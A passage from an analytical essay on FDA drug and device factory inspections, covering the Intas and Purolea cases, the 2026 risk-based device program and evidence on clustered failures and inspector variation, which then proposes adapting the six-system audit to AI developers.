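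The separation is now routine at FDA. FDA's *Drug Shortages CY 2025* explains that staff who handle violations normally consult the agency's shortage staff while evaluating a case, and plan their response to limit disruption. The shortage staff can see the Form 483 from every drug inspection, and there were 2,590 of them in 2025. FDA says it helped prevent 330 shortages that year and identified only four new ones, compared with 55 in 2023. It is unclear how much of the improvement came from this coordination.

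ProPublica reported that FDA banned both Intas plants in 2023 but granted them more than 50 exemptions for particular drugs. Across the industry, FDA let in at least 150 drugs or ingredients from more than 20 banned factories over a dozen years. It required extra quality checks, sometimes by an independent laboratory, and outside consultants to verify the results. One former official told ProPublica that these safeguards made the chance of a bad drug "tiny".

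Current and former inspectors were less confident, because the safeguards still relied on companies that FDA had banned partly for unreliable or deceptive test results. FDA did not routinely test the exempted drugs itself. Janet Woodcock, who led its drug centre for many years, said testing was expensive but acknowledged that regular checks "would have enhanced our confidence". FDA also did not proactively search complaints for patterns of harm or tell the public about the exemptions. ProPublica counted more than 600 complaints about exempted drugs from the two Intas plants and one owned by Sun Pharma, another Indian company. These included about 70 hospitalisations and nine deaths, though the drugs may not have caused any of them.

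The reply therefore successfully defends the verdict rule, but it also makes the exemption a serious safety decision in its own right. If FDA can't trust a firm's quality unit, evidence that an exempted drug is safe has to come from somewhere else, and doctors need to know about the exemption so they can watch for problems. FDA's extra checks provided only part of that evidence, and FDA kept the exemption secret from doctors.

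An inspector who knows that a harsh report could interrupt cancer treatment may also be tempted to write a milder one. The Intas form shows no sign of this, but the temptation will be greatest at firms with few competitors, whose failures would do the most damage.

### Do systems audits reward good paperwork?

Auditors who examine a system spend much of their time reading procedures, logs and reports, so a company might pass with well-written documents that don't match what its staff do. This objection applies especially to FDA, because its inspectors use the quality system's records to decide where else to look.

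Intas had much of the paperwork an auditor would hope to see. Its procedure for counting microbes required analysts to count merged colonies separately, and a second analyst checked the counts. The firm also had a data integrity procedure and a proper assessment of its weaknesses in computer control. It told FDA that no sample from its cleanest areas had exceeded the action limit between January 2020 and the inspection. That record of nearly three years could have reassured an auditor who did not look at the plates.

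The objection is therefore right about audits that stop at documents, and it applies at least as much to checklists with questions such as "Does the firm have a counting procedure?" and "Does a second person check?" Intas had also promised specific remedies after the 2019 inspection, but a written promise is easy to accept and hard to verify from an office. The plant was exposed in 2022 by evidence its staff had not prepared for an inspector to read.

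Raw data are the original output of a test, before anyone summarises or corrects it. They help inspectors catch a false summary, because it has to match many other records of the same work. At Intas, inspectors pieced together torn printouts from laboratory balances and found that the times on them did not match the official log. An analyst had weighed samples of the same batches repeatedly, and he told inspectors that he had not reported all the results. But some instruments kept no electronic copy, so a result could be lost when an employee threw away the printout.

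Even a computer's log of changes, which auditors often use to see who altered a record, can be incomplete. At another Intas plant, in Dehradun, a quality assurance employee asked a software vendor to replace one worker's identification number with another's in a batch record, according to FDA's *Warning Letter 320-26-57* (2026). The log did not record the change. Inspectors learned of it from written messages between the employee and the vendor. Intas said the vendor's changes only corrected inaccuracies, which may be true, but nobody could have confirmed it from the log.

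Direct observation can reveal things that never enter a record. One inspector at Sanand watched a production worker change the reported time of an operation before saving it. The software logged changes only after a save, so a reviewer would have seen a normal entry. But observation covers only a short period, and people often behave better when watched, so good behaviour during a visit is weaker evidence than bad behaviour.

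Unannounced visits reduce the time available for hiding things. In 2022, three FDA inspectors arrived without warning at a Sun Pharma plant in India and found what looked like metal shavings on equipment and water leaking near sterile areas. But surprise does not last long, and the Intas employee with the acid needed only the time it took inspectors to walk towards him. Staff said the discarded papers dated from 21 and 22 November, so some were from the day before the inspection. Employees may have been preparing for the visit, or they may have thrown records away every day.

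An auditor who picks a few results and traces them back to plates, printouts and people makes deception much harder, because staff would have to falsify the physical evidence and give matching accounts. A determined fraud could still escape detection. If the truck had left an hour earlier, the inspectors might have listed fewer problems on the Form 483.

The Sanand findings included faulty products as well as paperwork problems. A US customer received a vial in the wrong carton, and a drug's impurity level exceeded its limit once the data were processed properly. False records matter mainly because they prevent anyone from knowing how many other products have such faults.

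### Purolea and procedures written by AI

A company can now use AI to produce convincing procedures without understanding them. In October 2025, FDA inspected Purolea Cosmetics Lab, a maker of homeopathic drugs in Michigan. According to FDA's *Warning Letter 320-26-58* (2026), sent on 2 April, the firm had used AI agents to write its drug specifications, procedures and master production records without properly reviewing them. This was the first time FDA had cited a drug manufacturer for improper reliance on AI, according to DLA Piper's *FDA warning letter highlights risks of using AI in drug manufacturing* (2026).

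Purolea had also sold drugs without first showing that its production process reliably makes a sound product, a step called validation. When inspectors pointed this out, the firm said it had not known of the requirement because its AI agent never mentioned it. A competent quality unit should have caught the omission in review. Inspectors also found problems that no document would have shown, including insects and filth in the factory.

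FDA told Purolea, which had stopped making drugs, that an authorised person from the quality unit must review and clear any AI output if production resumes, but it did not forbid the use of AI. It also said a qualified consultant should carry out "a comprehensive six-system audit" of the whole operation.

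## How medical device inspections moved from subsystems to risk in 2026

FDA stopped using a similar method for medical devices two months before it told Purolea to get a six-system audit. From 1999, device inspectors used the Quality System Inspection Technique (QSIT), which divided a manufacturer into subsystems. Since 2 February 2026, they have chosen what to examine mainly based on the risks to patients. FDA's own explanations suggest that it made the change mainly to match an international standard. If it had done so because fixed subsystems had failed, that would count against building an AI audit on them.

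### The technique used from 1999

FDA's *Guide to Inspections of Quality Systems* (1999) contrasts two ways to inspect a firm. In a bottom-up inspection, the inspector starts with a quality problem, such as a report of a faulty device, and works back through the firm's quality system. The Quality System Inspection Technique (QSIT) was top-down. In each subsystem, inspectors first checked whether the firm had documented suitable procedures, then sampled records to see whether staff followed them.

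The technique had seven subsystems. After discussions with industry, FDA chose four of them as the foundation of a firm's quality system:

- Management controls cover whether senior managers provide enough resources and make sure the quality system works.
- Design controls cover how the firm plans, tests and changes a device's design.
- Corrective and preventive action covers how the firm collects information about problems, finds their causes and stops them from recurring.
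- Production and process controls cover whether manufacturing reliably produces devices that meet their specifications.

The other three subsystems covered facilities and equipment; materials; and documents, records and changes. They applied to the whole firm, so inspectors assessed them while inspecting the main four.

None of the six drug systems is devoted to design, but devices need one that is, because a device made exactly to specification can still hurt people if the design is bad. Congress gave FDA authority over design controls in 1990, after findings that faulty design caused a significant proportion of device recalls.

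FDA suggested spending about a day on each of the four main subsystems, or roughly a week in all with some time to spare. Inspectors began and ended with management controls. At the start they could check only that the firm had policies, procedures and a responsible manager. By the end they had evidence from the other subsystems about whether managers were doing their job. For example, if inspectors had found quality problems that executives seemed not to know about, the firm's management reviews might have been too infrequent.

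Many inspections were shorter. In the 2023 version of its device program, FDA described an abbreviated inspection that covered corrective and preventive action plus either design or production. Inspectors chose between the two based on complaints, recent changes and what they had found so far. If none of these made the choice clear, they alternated between visits. Every routine inspection therefore covered corrective and preventive action, much as every routine drug inspection covers the quality system.

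### Following a complaint through the firm

An invented example shows how the subsystems were connected. A company makes pumps that deliver medicine into a vein, and several hospitals have complained that the alarm doesn't sound when the tube is blocked.

The inspector samples the complaints and checks whether staff entered them into the corrective action system completely, accurately and on time. The inspector then compares the complaints with service records and finds that repair technicians had reported the same fault, but nobody at the company had connected their reports to the complaints. Finally, the inspector reads the company's investigation into the silent alarms to check whether it went deep enough to find the cause and whether the problem stopped after the company acted.

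If the company blamed its software and rewrote part of it, the inspector would follow the complaint into design controls and check whether the company properly tested the new version before releasing it and whether the change could have created a new hazard. If the company blamed badly soldered speakers, the inspector would move to production. The first item on QSIT's list of reasons for choosing a manufacturing process to examine was evidence of process problems from the corrective action system. The inspector would read production records for recent batches and, if they showed faults, check the calibration of the soldering equipment and the study meant to prove the process reliable.

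If a silent alarm had contributed to an injury, the inspector would also check whether the company had reported the injury to FDA. The inspector would finish by reviewing the managers and what they had known about the alarms. QSIT thus had its own version of the follow-up rule.

### The 2026 program

FDA's *Inspection of Medical Device Manufacturers* (2026) sets out the replacement, Compliance Program 7382.850. The program took effect on the same day as new legal requirements for device makers, which FDA wrote mainly by adopting ISO 13485, the international standard for quality management at device companies.

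FDA sorts the requirements into six areas and divides these into a total of 54 elements, such as complaint handling and internal audits.

| Area | What FDA wants to ensure | Elements | Elements on the fixed list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management oversight | Senior managers maintain an effective quality system and take risk into account | 14 | 3 |
| Design and development | The design results in a safe device that does its job | 12 | 7 |
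| Production and service provision | The firm plans, monitors and controls its manufacturing and servicing | 11 | 4 |
| Measurement, analysis and improvement | The firm identifies risks and reduces them | 10 | 7 |
| Change control | Staff assess the effects of a change before they make it | 4 | 1 |
| Outsourcing and purchasing | Contracted work and purchased parts meet requirements | 3 | 1 |

Inspectors also check four other sets of FDA requirements where they apply. These cover reports of deaths, injuries and malfunctions; reports of recalls and other corrections; the tracking of certain devices to patients; and the unique codes that identify devices.

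How much an inspector must cover depends on which of two models applies. Model 2 has a fixed list of 23 elements, one of which applies only to sterile products. Inspectors use it for firms with no inspection history, for firms whose risk factors call for a fuller inspection, and before FDA approves a device in the highest risk class. Model 1 requires only one element from each of the six areas. It applies to most other visits, including routine inspections of firms with an acceptable record and inspections prompted by a complaint. At an online town hall about the program for manufacturers on 1 April, FDA regulatory officer Kimberly Lewandowski-Walker said that inspectors routinely cover more than the minimum (FDA, 2026).

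Under both models, inspectors begin by identifying risks to patients. Before the visit, they look at injury reports, recalls and consumer complaints. At the firm, they read its risk management records, which describe what could go wrong with a device and how the firm controls each risk. The pump company's records might list a silent alarm as a hazard and an automatic self-test as the control. The inspector could then choose elements that would show whether the self-test works, such as software validation and complaint handling. A QSIT inspector would normally have started with the company's procedures.

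FDA kept much of the older reasoning. Inspectors should still consider examining more elements if they find something objectionable, and FDA notes that checking one requirement may require checking others in different areas. For example, it treats weak purchasing and weak product checks as related, because controlling components depends on both. FDA also kept a milder form of the verdict rule. A significant deficiency in one area should initially put an inspection in FDA's most serious class, but FDA ties this to evidence of harm or significant risk.

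### Access to internal audits

FDA's policy of not reading a firm's internal audits used to apply to devices too, and it also covered management reviews and supplier audits. Inspectors could still examine the procedures and schedules and ask an auditor how the audits worked. If serious problems had existed both before and after the last internal audit, inspectors could infer that the audit had been poor.

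Inspectors can now read all three kinds of record, including those firms wrote before February 2026. Keisha Thomas, who works on device compliance at FDA, said inspectors are expected to review these processes in Model 2 inspections. In other inspections, whether they review them depends on the focus. If design faults have caused a major recall, for instance, inspectors may look at how the firm audited its design work.

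This helps inspectors a great deal. They can learn from an internal audit that the pump company knew two years ago that nobody compared complaints with repairs, and from the management review that executives postponed the fix. Without those records, an inspector might mistake the failure for an honest oversight. Companies may write less candid audits as a result, though it is too early to know.

### Why FDA made the change

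FDA's stated reasons are mostly about harmonisation. *Medical Devices; Quality System Regulation Amendments* (FDA, 2024) states that the agency was amending its rules to "harmonize and modernize" them by converging with the international standard. In a bulletin to foreign colleagues, FDA (2024) added that it wanted to reduce the burden on manufacturers and that the rule emphasised risk-based decisions. The law firm AGG noted in *Harmony and Me* that FDA already intended to replace QSIT with an approach that would fit the new regulation.

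At the town hall, FDA's Karen Masley-Joseph said the agency had dropped QSIT because it was aligned with the old regulation. Thomas gave harmonisation as the reason for opening up internal audits, too. Neither said that QSIT had become a checklist or had let dangerous devices through.

QSIT, like the drug program, was a systems audit that contained checklists. Its guide has 38 numbered objectives for the four main subsystems, and many begin with "verify", "confirm" or "determine". FDA published the guide, so any firm could prepare. Inspectors had about a day for each subsystem, and one in a hurry could have worked through the objectives mechanically. But FDA told inspectors that they were not bound to follow every sentence, directed them from one subsystem to another, and asked for an overall judgement of management.

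FDA's other decisions also suggest that it still saw value in fixed coverage. It had revised its program for drug ingredients only five months earlier and kept the six systems. Model 2 of the new device program also has a fixed list.

The move to ISO 13485 was probably the main reason FDA dropped QSIT, but the decision to let risk guide inspectors was at least partly FDA's own preference. ISO 13485 sets requirements for manufacturers, not for how regulators inspect them, so FDA could have rewritten the QSIT guide to match the new requirements. It could also have adopted the approach of the Medical Device Single Audit Program, in which one audit by a recognised organisation serves regulators in several countries. FDA accepts these audits in place of its own routine inspections, but Masley-Joseph said that its inspectors would not follow the program's approach. Letting risk guide inspections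 does fit ISO 13485, which requires firms to manage risk throughout their quality systems.

### What FDA gave up

The most important loss is that inspections no longer predictably cover corrective action. Under Model 1, inspectors need to choose only one of the ten elements in measurement, analysis and improvement, so they can skip both complaint handling and corrective action. Asked where complaints fit in, Thomas said inspectors may request complaint data early in the visit and may examine complaint handling if they select that element.

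An inspector could therefore use a firm's complaint file to decide where to look without checking that the file is complete. QSIT required that check. At a firm like Intas, where staff destroyed records, skipping it could misdirect the whole inspection. Inspectors still check whether firms report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions, which should catch some of the worst omissions.

Relying on the firm's risk records creates a similar problem, because a firm will not have recorded a hazard it overlooked. FDA also has inspectors use outside data, and it may act when a firm has underestimated a risk or let its assessment of one go out of date. These safeguards work best after a hazard has caused a problem that someone reported.

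Results are also harder to compare, because two inspectors could choose different elements at the same firm and both choices could be correct under the program. Thomas said FDA will not publish a replacement for the QSIT guide, which had flow charts and explained each objective. The new program mostly lists the elements beside the numbers of the clauses they come from.

In return, every Model 1 inspection covers at least part of design, production, management, change control and purchasing, whereas an abbreviated QSIT inspection could leave out design or production altogether. Whether this is better depends on the firm. Checking one element of design may be enough to reveal widespread disorder in the department, but it could easily miss a single bad decision.

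FDA also dropped its statistical sampling tables, which inspectors had used to decide how many records to read and what they could conclude about how common a fault was. One table was for 95% confidence and another for 99%, which FDA suggested for riskier products such as life-supporting devices.

The arithmetic is the same as for a random sample of tablets. If 10% of a firm's records were faulty, an inspector who read 29 at random would find no faults only about 5% of the time. An inspector who finds no faults in 29 records can therefore be 95% confident that fewer than 10% are faulty. For 99% confidence, the inspector would need 44 records without a fault.

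Inspectors now select records according to the product's risks and their own experience, which often works better for finding rare but serious problems. For example, staff might have wrongly classed 15 serious injuries as minor in a file of 3,000 complaints. A random sample of 29 complaints would include at least one of the 15 only about 14% of the time, while an inspector who searched the file for the word "hospital" might find several within an hour. But that inspector could not say what share of the complaints was misclassified, and the firm could object that the examples were unrepresentative.

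### Fixed or risk-led coverage

Under its two inspection models, FDA uses a fixed list when it knows little about a firm and gives inspectors more freedom once the firm has a record. The same approach seems sensible for AI audits. The first auditors of AI developers will mostly know little about the firms they inspect. They will have few earlier audits to learn from, and probably less outside evidence of harm than FDA gets from injury reports. If they chose what to examine based on risk alone, they would depend heavily on the company's own account of its risks. A fixed minimum set of checks would reduce that dependence and make the first results comparable between companies.

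Auditors could also combine the two ways of sampling by reading every evaluation result that had worried the company's staff plus 29 of the others chosen at random.

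## How much one failed system says about the others

An inspector who finds one failed system can stay to examine the factory's other systems or move on to another factory. Staying makes more sense if failures tend to occur together. They might do so for several reasons, and what the inspector looks for depends on the reason.

### Three ways failures can be connected

Several systems can fail because of a shared cause, such as weak management. If managers cut spending everywhere and punish staff who report problems, both cleaning and laboratory testing may get worse, even though neither affects the other. Pharma Manufacturing describes a maker of over-the-counter drugs whose managers scolded quality control staff for reporting bad news and kept the production lines running no matter what. An inspector who suspects such a cause should check other systems under the same managers.

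A defect can also pass from one system to the next. If a contaminated ingredient gets through the materials system, production staff may follow every instruction and still make contaminated tablets, which packaging staff then put in the right bottles. Production and packaging have not necessarily failed, even though the tablets are dangerous. The inspector's main job here is to trace where the ingredient went.

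Finally, a failure in one system can make the evidence about other systems unreliable. The FDA found that many Indian plants retested drug samples that had failed purity tests, deleted the records of the failures and exported the batches that later passed, according to Instrument Business Outlook. A passing result from such a laboratory is weak evidence about production, because the laboratory might have reported a pass even if the drug was impure. Production may still be in good order, but the inspector needs other evidence to conclude that.

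A quality unit's failure can involve all three. The unit may be weak because executives denied it staff and authority, and they may have neglected other parts of the firm. A weak unit approves defective materials and batches. It also reviews the other systems' records, which are less trustworthy if nobody has checked them properly, as at Intas. This is a good reason to examine the quality system on every visit.

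### An example with assumed numbers

Suppose a firm has six systems, each with a 10% chance of having failed. An inspector examines one or two of them and always determines correctly whether they have failed. How likely is it that at least one of four unexamined systems has failed?

If failures are independent, the inspector's findings don't change the chance of a failure among the four unexamined systems. The chance that all four are sound is 0.9⁴, or about 66%, so the chance that at least one has failed is about 34%. The follow-up rule would be useless, because the inspector would be just as likely to find a failure in new systems at any other firm.

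Now suppose firms differ. One firm in ten is weak, and each of its systems has a 55% chance of having failed. At the other firms the chance is 5%. The average is still 10% (0.1 × 0.55 + 0.9 × 0.05), and the inspector can't tell in advance which firms are weak.

If the inspector examines one system and finds that it has failed, the calculation has three steps:

1. Of 1,000 firms, 100 are weak, and the examined system has failed at 55 of them. It has also failed at 45 of the 900 others. A firm where it has failed therefore has a 55% chance of being weak.
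2. At a weak firm, the chance that at least one of four other systems has failed is 1 − 0.45⁴, or 95.9%. At any other firm it is 1 − 0.95⁴, or 18.5%.
3. The overall chance is 0.55 × 0.959 + 0.45 × 0.185, or 61%.

If the inspector examines two systems and both pass, the firm is probably not weak. Both would pass at about 20 of the 100 weak firms and 812 of the 900 others, so only 2.4% of the firms that pass are weak. The chance that at least one of the other four systems fails is 0.024 × 0.959 + 0.976 × 0.185, or 20%.

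| What the inspector has found | Chance of a failure among the other four if failures are independent | The same chance if one firm in ten is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 34% | 26% |
| One system examined, and it failed | 34% | 61% |
| Two examined, and both passed | 34% | 20% |
| Two examined, and one failed | 34% | 47% |
| Two examined, and both failed | 34% | 91% |

The table also shows the effect of losing trustworthy evidence. An inspector who passed two systems would put the chance of a failure elsewhere at 20%. If the inspector then learned that staff had invented the records for both, the estimate would have to go back up to at least 26%. It should probably go higher, because inventing records is itself a sign of a weak firm.

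The verdict rule condemns a firm if any of its six systems has failed. If each system has a 10% chance of failing, independently of the others, the rule condemns 1 − 0.9⁶, or 47%, of firms. If instead one firm in ten is weak, the rule condemns 99.2% of the weak firms and 26.5% of the others, or 34% of all firms. (The matching 34% in the table is a coincidence.) The same number of systems fail in both cases, but the failures are spread across fewer firms when they cluster.

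Most condemned firms would have only one failed system (76% of them if failures are independent, and 64% if some firms are weak), so the verdict alone does not mean that the rest of the firm is in a bad state.

In practice, regulators fail far fewer firms. The Medicine Maker reported that 93% of drug sites had favourable inspection outcomes in the FDA's 2024 financial year. If every inspection had covered all six systems and failures were independent, this would imply a failure rate of only about 1% per system.

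The benefit of following up also depends on how much firms differ. If half of all firms had a 15% failure rate per system and the other half had 5%, the average would again be 10%. But the chance of at least one failure among the other four systems would be 40% after one failure and 32% after two passes. An inspector with a long list of factories to visit might reasonably ignore a difference that small.

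### What inspection records show

Bad results tend to recur at the same plants. *Regulator Heterogeneity and Endogenous Efforts to Close the Information Asymmetry Gap* (Macher, Mayo and Nickerson, 2011) uses FDA records to study how inspectors differ. An earlier draft, *Exploring the Information Asymmetry Gap*, covers 14,162 inspections of 3,753 drug plants from 1990 to 2003. If a plant's last inspection ended in "official action indicated", the most serious class, the next one was much more likely to end the same way. This held even after the researchers allowed for lasting differences between the most frequently inspected plants.

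This fits the idea that some firms are weak, but it does not show that failures in different systems tend to occur together in the same firm. A plant with a very poor laboratory and five other systems that work well could get a bad result on every visit, and these data would not distinguish it from a plant where all six systems were failing.

Inspection results can also predict problems with products. Ball, Siemsen and Shah (2017), in *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?*, compared inspections of medical device plants with later recalls over seven years, using data that included 4,767 inspections and 2,863 recalls. They estimated how the risk of a recall at any given time varied with the latest inspection result, and found that results reliably predicted recalls. In one model in their appendix, the risk was about a third lower after an inspection that called for no action than after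 one in the most serious class.

Recalls are a better test than later violations, because an inspector who has become complacent might report fewer violations. Ball told Cutting Tool Engineering that recalls are "hard to manipulate". Recalls are still an imperfect test, since a firm that ignores complaints may recall fewer products than it should.

A good inspection result becomes less informative with time. *Decay, shock, and renewal* (Anand, Gray and Siemsen, 2012) used FDA inspection data to follow drug plants around the world and found that staff at many of them became less careful about following quality procedures. Inspections halted the decline, which was much worse at some plants than at others. Anand says in the University of Illinois News Bureau's *Tendency of operational routines to falter is widespread but fixable* that this happens because "people inevitably get complacent about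 following steps".

More recent data support the same conclusion. Cuddy, Lu and Ridley (2023), in *FDA Global Drug Inspections*, studied 2012 to 2022, a period that included the pandemic, which interrupted many inspections. They found that compliance was worse when more time had passed since the last visit, according to Eglovitch (2023), in *FDA's lack of onsite inspections may have compromised drug quality, study says*. Between 2019 and 2021, the share of inspections in the most serious class also doubled, both in the United States, from 14%, and abroad, from 9%. Much of that rise may have come from which plants FDA chose, because those it inspected during the pandemic were nearly twice as likely to have a history of problems.

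The study by Anand and colleagues also offers the best evidence here of a shared cause. Compliance got worse after mergers but improved after acquisitions. Anand suggested that mergers distract staff with power struggles and fears of losing their jobs, while a healthier buyer may bring better quality control from its headquarters. According to Pharma Manufacturing, the plants with the best records had senior managers who insisted on the procedures even under cost or delivery pressure. A commentary in the Medical Industry Leadership Institute's *Better, But for How Long?* (2014) adds that larger firms with several sites declined less than firms with one.

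Head office and senior managers can affect every system in a plant, so their influence probably extends beyond the laboratory. But the researchers did not compare systems within a plant, and a new owner might have improved compliance by fixing only the worst system.

Bad inspection results may even make the drug supply more reliable. *Obligatory Responses to FDA Inspection Outcomes and Future Drug Shortages*, by Wang, Ball and colleagues, found fewer later shortages after unfavourable inspections, according to the University of Illinois's business school (Gies Business, 2025). This contradicts a common belief that FDA citations cause shortages. One plausible explanation is that firms repair faults that would otherwise have stopped production. A severe shortage did follow an inspection of Intas, but that case may be unusual.

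### Why these studies do not settle the question

None of these studies measures links between systems. They mostly use one result for the whole inspection. *Scale and Capacity Limits in Decentralized FDA Food-Safety Enforcement* (2026) also measures serious violations at food businesses this way. FDA has given drug sites a single compliance score from 1 to 10, and a 4 could mean that one system is terrible or that all six are mediocre.

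Researchers could do better with the inspectors' written findings. The appendix to Ball and colleagues reproduces some from device plants, each with the number of the regulation that the firm broke. One firm had inadequate controls on its suppliers. It had also changed its procedures for suppliers who refused audits without opening the corrective action that its own rules required. These faults belong to different parts of the device quality system, but both involve suppliers. A researcher could use the regulation numbers to sort thousands of such findings by system and count how often faults in each pair of systems occur together.

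The count would be misleading without a record of which systems the inspectors had examined. Inspectors examine more systems at firms where they have already found problems, so they discover more failures there. Using only full inspections would reduce this bias. Inspected plants are not a random sample either. In preliminary figures that Macher presented, plants with a result in the most serious class were 13% more likely to be inspected, according to Pharma Manufacturing.

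It would also help if inspectors recorded which systems were sound. *Measuring Pharmaceutical Quality*, a 2014 Brookings slide deck, proposed that inspectors grade quality across the six systems, including good performance as well as failures. Researchers could use such grades to replace the assumed numbers in the example with real ones.

For now, the follow-up rule rests on a plausible account of how firms work and on indirect evidence. No comparable archive of inspections exists for AI developers, so an auditor who applies the rule to them will have even less evidence to rely on.

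### How much depends on the inspector

Some apparent differences between firms are differences between inspectors. In the draft by Macher and colleagues, 18% of the investigators they assessed individually had a statistically significant effect on the inspection result. For this group, the chance of a result in the most serious class was 17 percentage points higher on average, and for the most extreme it was 44 points higher. These figures are provisional, and they may not apply to FDA today because more than half of the inspections in the draft followed an earlier result in the most serious class, a far higher share than recent figures suggest.

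Training and practice explain part of the difference. Investigators who had taken a course on sterilisation were about 26 percentage points more likely to reach the most serious result, while those who had taken a course on active ingredients were about 33 points less likely. Investigators who had done ten inspections in the past year were 20 points more likely to reach it than those who had done five. Experience from the year before that generally had no such effect, perhaps because people forget. This matters because the FDA struggles to keep experienced staff, the subject of GAO's *FDA Should Implement Strategies to Retain Its Inspection Workforce* (2024).

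The differences seem to have persisted. Pharma Manufacturing's *10 companies hit by FDA's 2025 inspection crackdown* reports that a congressional analysis of inspections from 2014 to 2024 found stark variation, with some investigators finding problems at nearly every site they visited. The variation could partly reflect which plants each investigator visited.

Banking allows a cleaner comparison because federal and state supervisors take turns examining the same banks on a timetable set by law. Seru found in *Regulatory Capture in Banking and Consequences for Financial Market Regulation* that federal supervisors lowered a bank's rating almost twice as often as state supervisors did. Both applied the same rules to the same banks, so most of the difference probably came from the supervisors.

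Strict inspectors could make unrelated failures look connected. Suppose all firms are identical, but one inspector in ten fails 55% of the systems they inspect and the rest fail 5%. The inspection records would show the same clustering as in the example with weak firms. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would need different inspectors to examine the same firm, ideally without seeing each other's results.

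Ball and colleagues also found that inspection results became an unreliable predictor of recalls as an investigator returned to the same plant. Compared with an investigator's first visit, the risk of a recall was 21% higher after the second and 57% higher after the third. In the appendix, an earlier bad result did not predict whether FDA would send the same investigator back, which is evidence against the explanation that repeat visits went to troubled plants. The risk rose only when no colleague had inspected the plant between the investigator's visits. Ball suspected complacency, according to Outsourcing-Pharma's *Rotating FDA inspections at manufacturers to reduce medical device recall rate* (2017).

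Jin and Lee (2014), in *A Tale of Repetition*, found a similar pattern in Florida restaurant inspections from 2003 to 2010. An inspector new to a restaurant reported 12.7% to 17.5% more violations than a returning inspector did on a second visit. Jin and Lee attribute this partly to fresh eyes and partly to differences in how strict inspectors are.

Ball and colleagues recommend rotating investigators between plants. This need not waste their experience, because an investigator can do many inspections a year without returning to the same plant. But a newcomer must spend time learning how the plant works. This would take longer at an AI developer, where the auditor might have to understand unusual internal software before finding anything.

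### Can a bad first finding bias the rest of the inspection?

An inspector who has just found torn-up test results will probably read the next ambiguous record less charitably. If the follow-up rule leads to harsher judgements as well as more checks, one failure could be recorded as several. The inspector would then seem to have confirmed the suspicion that prompted the search.

Research on food safety suggests that finding one failed system may bias an inspector's judgment of the others. Ibanez and Toffel, in *How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment*, argue that the violations an inspector sees at one business affect the inspector's expectations and attitude at the next. The effect could be stronger within a single firm, where the inspector has better reason to expect more trouble. Time pressure creates a bias in the other direction, because following up on a failure makes an inspection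 longer, and Ibanez and Toffel found about 5% fewer citations in inspections that risked running past the end of the inspector's shift.

The best reply is that the follow-up must produce its own evidence. A failed laboratory justifies spending a day in packaging, but it does not lower the standard of proof there. The 61% in the example is a reason to look, but the inspector will still find nothing 39% of the time. A finding about packaging should convince someone who knows nothing about the laboratory. FDA's requirements for written observations help enforce this.

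This reply addresses unsupported findings but not unequal effort. Suppose 2% of the packaging records at every firm contain a mistake. An inspector who reads ten records at a firm will find at least one mistake 18% of the time, while one who reads a hundred will do so 87% of the time. Each mistake would be real, but the firm with the failed laboratory would look worse than its competitors only because the inspector read more of its records.

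Inspectors can reduce this problem by reporting how many records they read and how they chose them, so that others can compare rates of mistakes as well as totals. They can also decide what counts as a failed system before they start the follow-up. If a judgement is close, a colleague who has not seen the laboratory findings could assess the packaging evidence, while the lead inspector works out whether the two problems have the same cause.

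## A six-system audit of an AI developer

People have called for an "FDA for AI" for about a decade, but most have wanted a regulator that approves AI products before sale. Factory inspection has played a minor part in the debate. An audit modelled on factory inspection would examine the developer instead of approving each model. This would avoid some known problems with the FDA comparison but create others.

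### Approval and inspection in the "FDA for AI" debate

In 2023, the emeritus professor Gary Marcus urged Congress to create an FDA-like regime that would weigh the risks and benefits of large-scale AI deployment. That December, the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) described what such a regime might involve. The institute interviewed 20 experts and compared general-purpose models such as GPT-4 with the riskiest class of medical devices. It recommended approval gates, points at which a developer must show that a model is safe enough before going further. It also recommended continuing audits as part of the approval process.

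AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) was more doubtful about copying FDA. It called an "FDA for AI" a "blunt metaphor" and took no position on whether the US needs a new regulator. But it also held that FDA has the most power before a product reaches the market, when the company most needs the agency's consent, and it covered factory audits only briefly, in an appendix. *Food and Drug Regulation* (2024), from NTIA, the US Commerce Department's technology policy agency, discussed product reviews, clinical trials, incident reports and labels, but not factories.

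The political scientist Daniel Carpenter and his co-author Carson Ezell examined the comparison most critically, in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They define approval regulation as a regime in which a regulator makes a firm test its product and then uses the results to decide whether the firm may proceed. The testing and the veto reinforce each other, because firms that need the regulator's permission test more and follow its methods more closely. They mention factory inspection as one of many other things the FDA does.

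Carpenter and Ezell then ask whether AI meets the conditions that make approval work for drugs. A drug is an identifiable molecule, and its likely harms, such as liver damage, are mostly known and measurable. The regulator also sees the trials at roughly the same time as the firm. An AI model is harder to identify because developers and customers can modify it. Nobody can list all its possible harms in advance, and a regulator might never see some of the tests, or even some of the models. They don't rule out approval for AI, since later policies or changes in the industry could create the missing conditions.

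Inspection avoids part of this critique. Carpenter wrote in an earlier draft of *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that drug approval regulates "the molecule even more than the firm". An inspector needs to identify only the firm, and the companies that make general-purpose models are mostly well known. Inspection can also exist without approval. Carpenter points out that the FDA inspects food producers but generally doesn't decide whether a food may go on sale.

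Inspection has less force, though, when a company doesn't need approval to sell its product. FDA can delay a company's next drug because of the state of its factory, but AI companies had no comparable approval requirement when the AI Now Institute compared the two industries. How much an AI auditor's findings matter will depend entirely on laws, contracts and company pledges.

### What it would mean for a developer to be in control

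The scheme below adapts FDA's six systems. FDA has not proposed it, and nobody has tried it on a real company. It keeps six systems because the main jobs in an AI company fit FDA's divisions fairly well, but another division might work just as well.

An AI developer would be in a state of control if its practices gave adequate assurance that its models stay within stated limits on risk, inside the company and after release. A critic can object that AI has no agreed product specification comparable to the dose on a tablet's label, which a laboratory can check. The AI Now Institute notes that regulators can judge a drug against an agreed measure of whether it works, called an "end point", while makers of general-purpose AI rarely make claims specific enough to test.

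AI developers have already written partial specifications in their safety frameworks and system cards, and some laws add requirements. An auditor can check whether the company is able to meet them. Much of a drug factory inspector's work is similar, and the FDA can act against a firm even if it finds no defective tablets.

The reply falls short because factory inspectors can rely on colleagues at FDA, who have already reviewed a new drug's trials and decided that its benefits justify its risks. A well-run factory therefore makes something that an independent body has judged worth taking. No independent body has made that judgment about most AI models, so a good audit result would show that a company keeps to its limits, but those limits could be far too loose. Auditors could reduce the risk of misunderstanding by publishing the limits beside the result and noting where competitors have set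 stricter ones.

### The six systems

| System of the AI developer | Counterpart in a drug factory | Its job | Examine next if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
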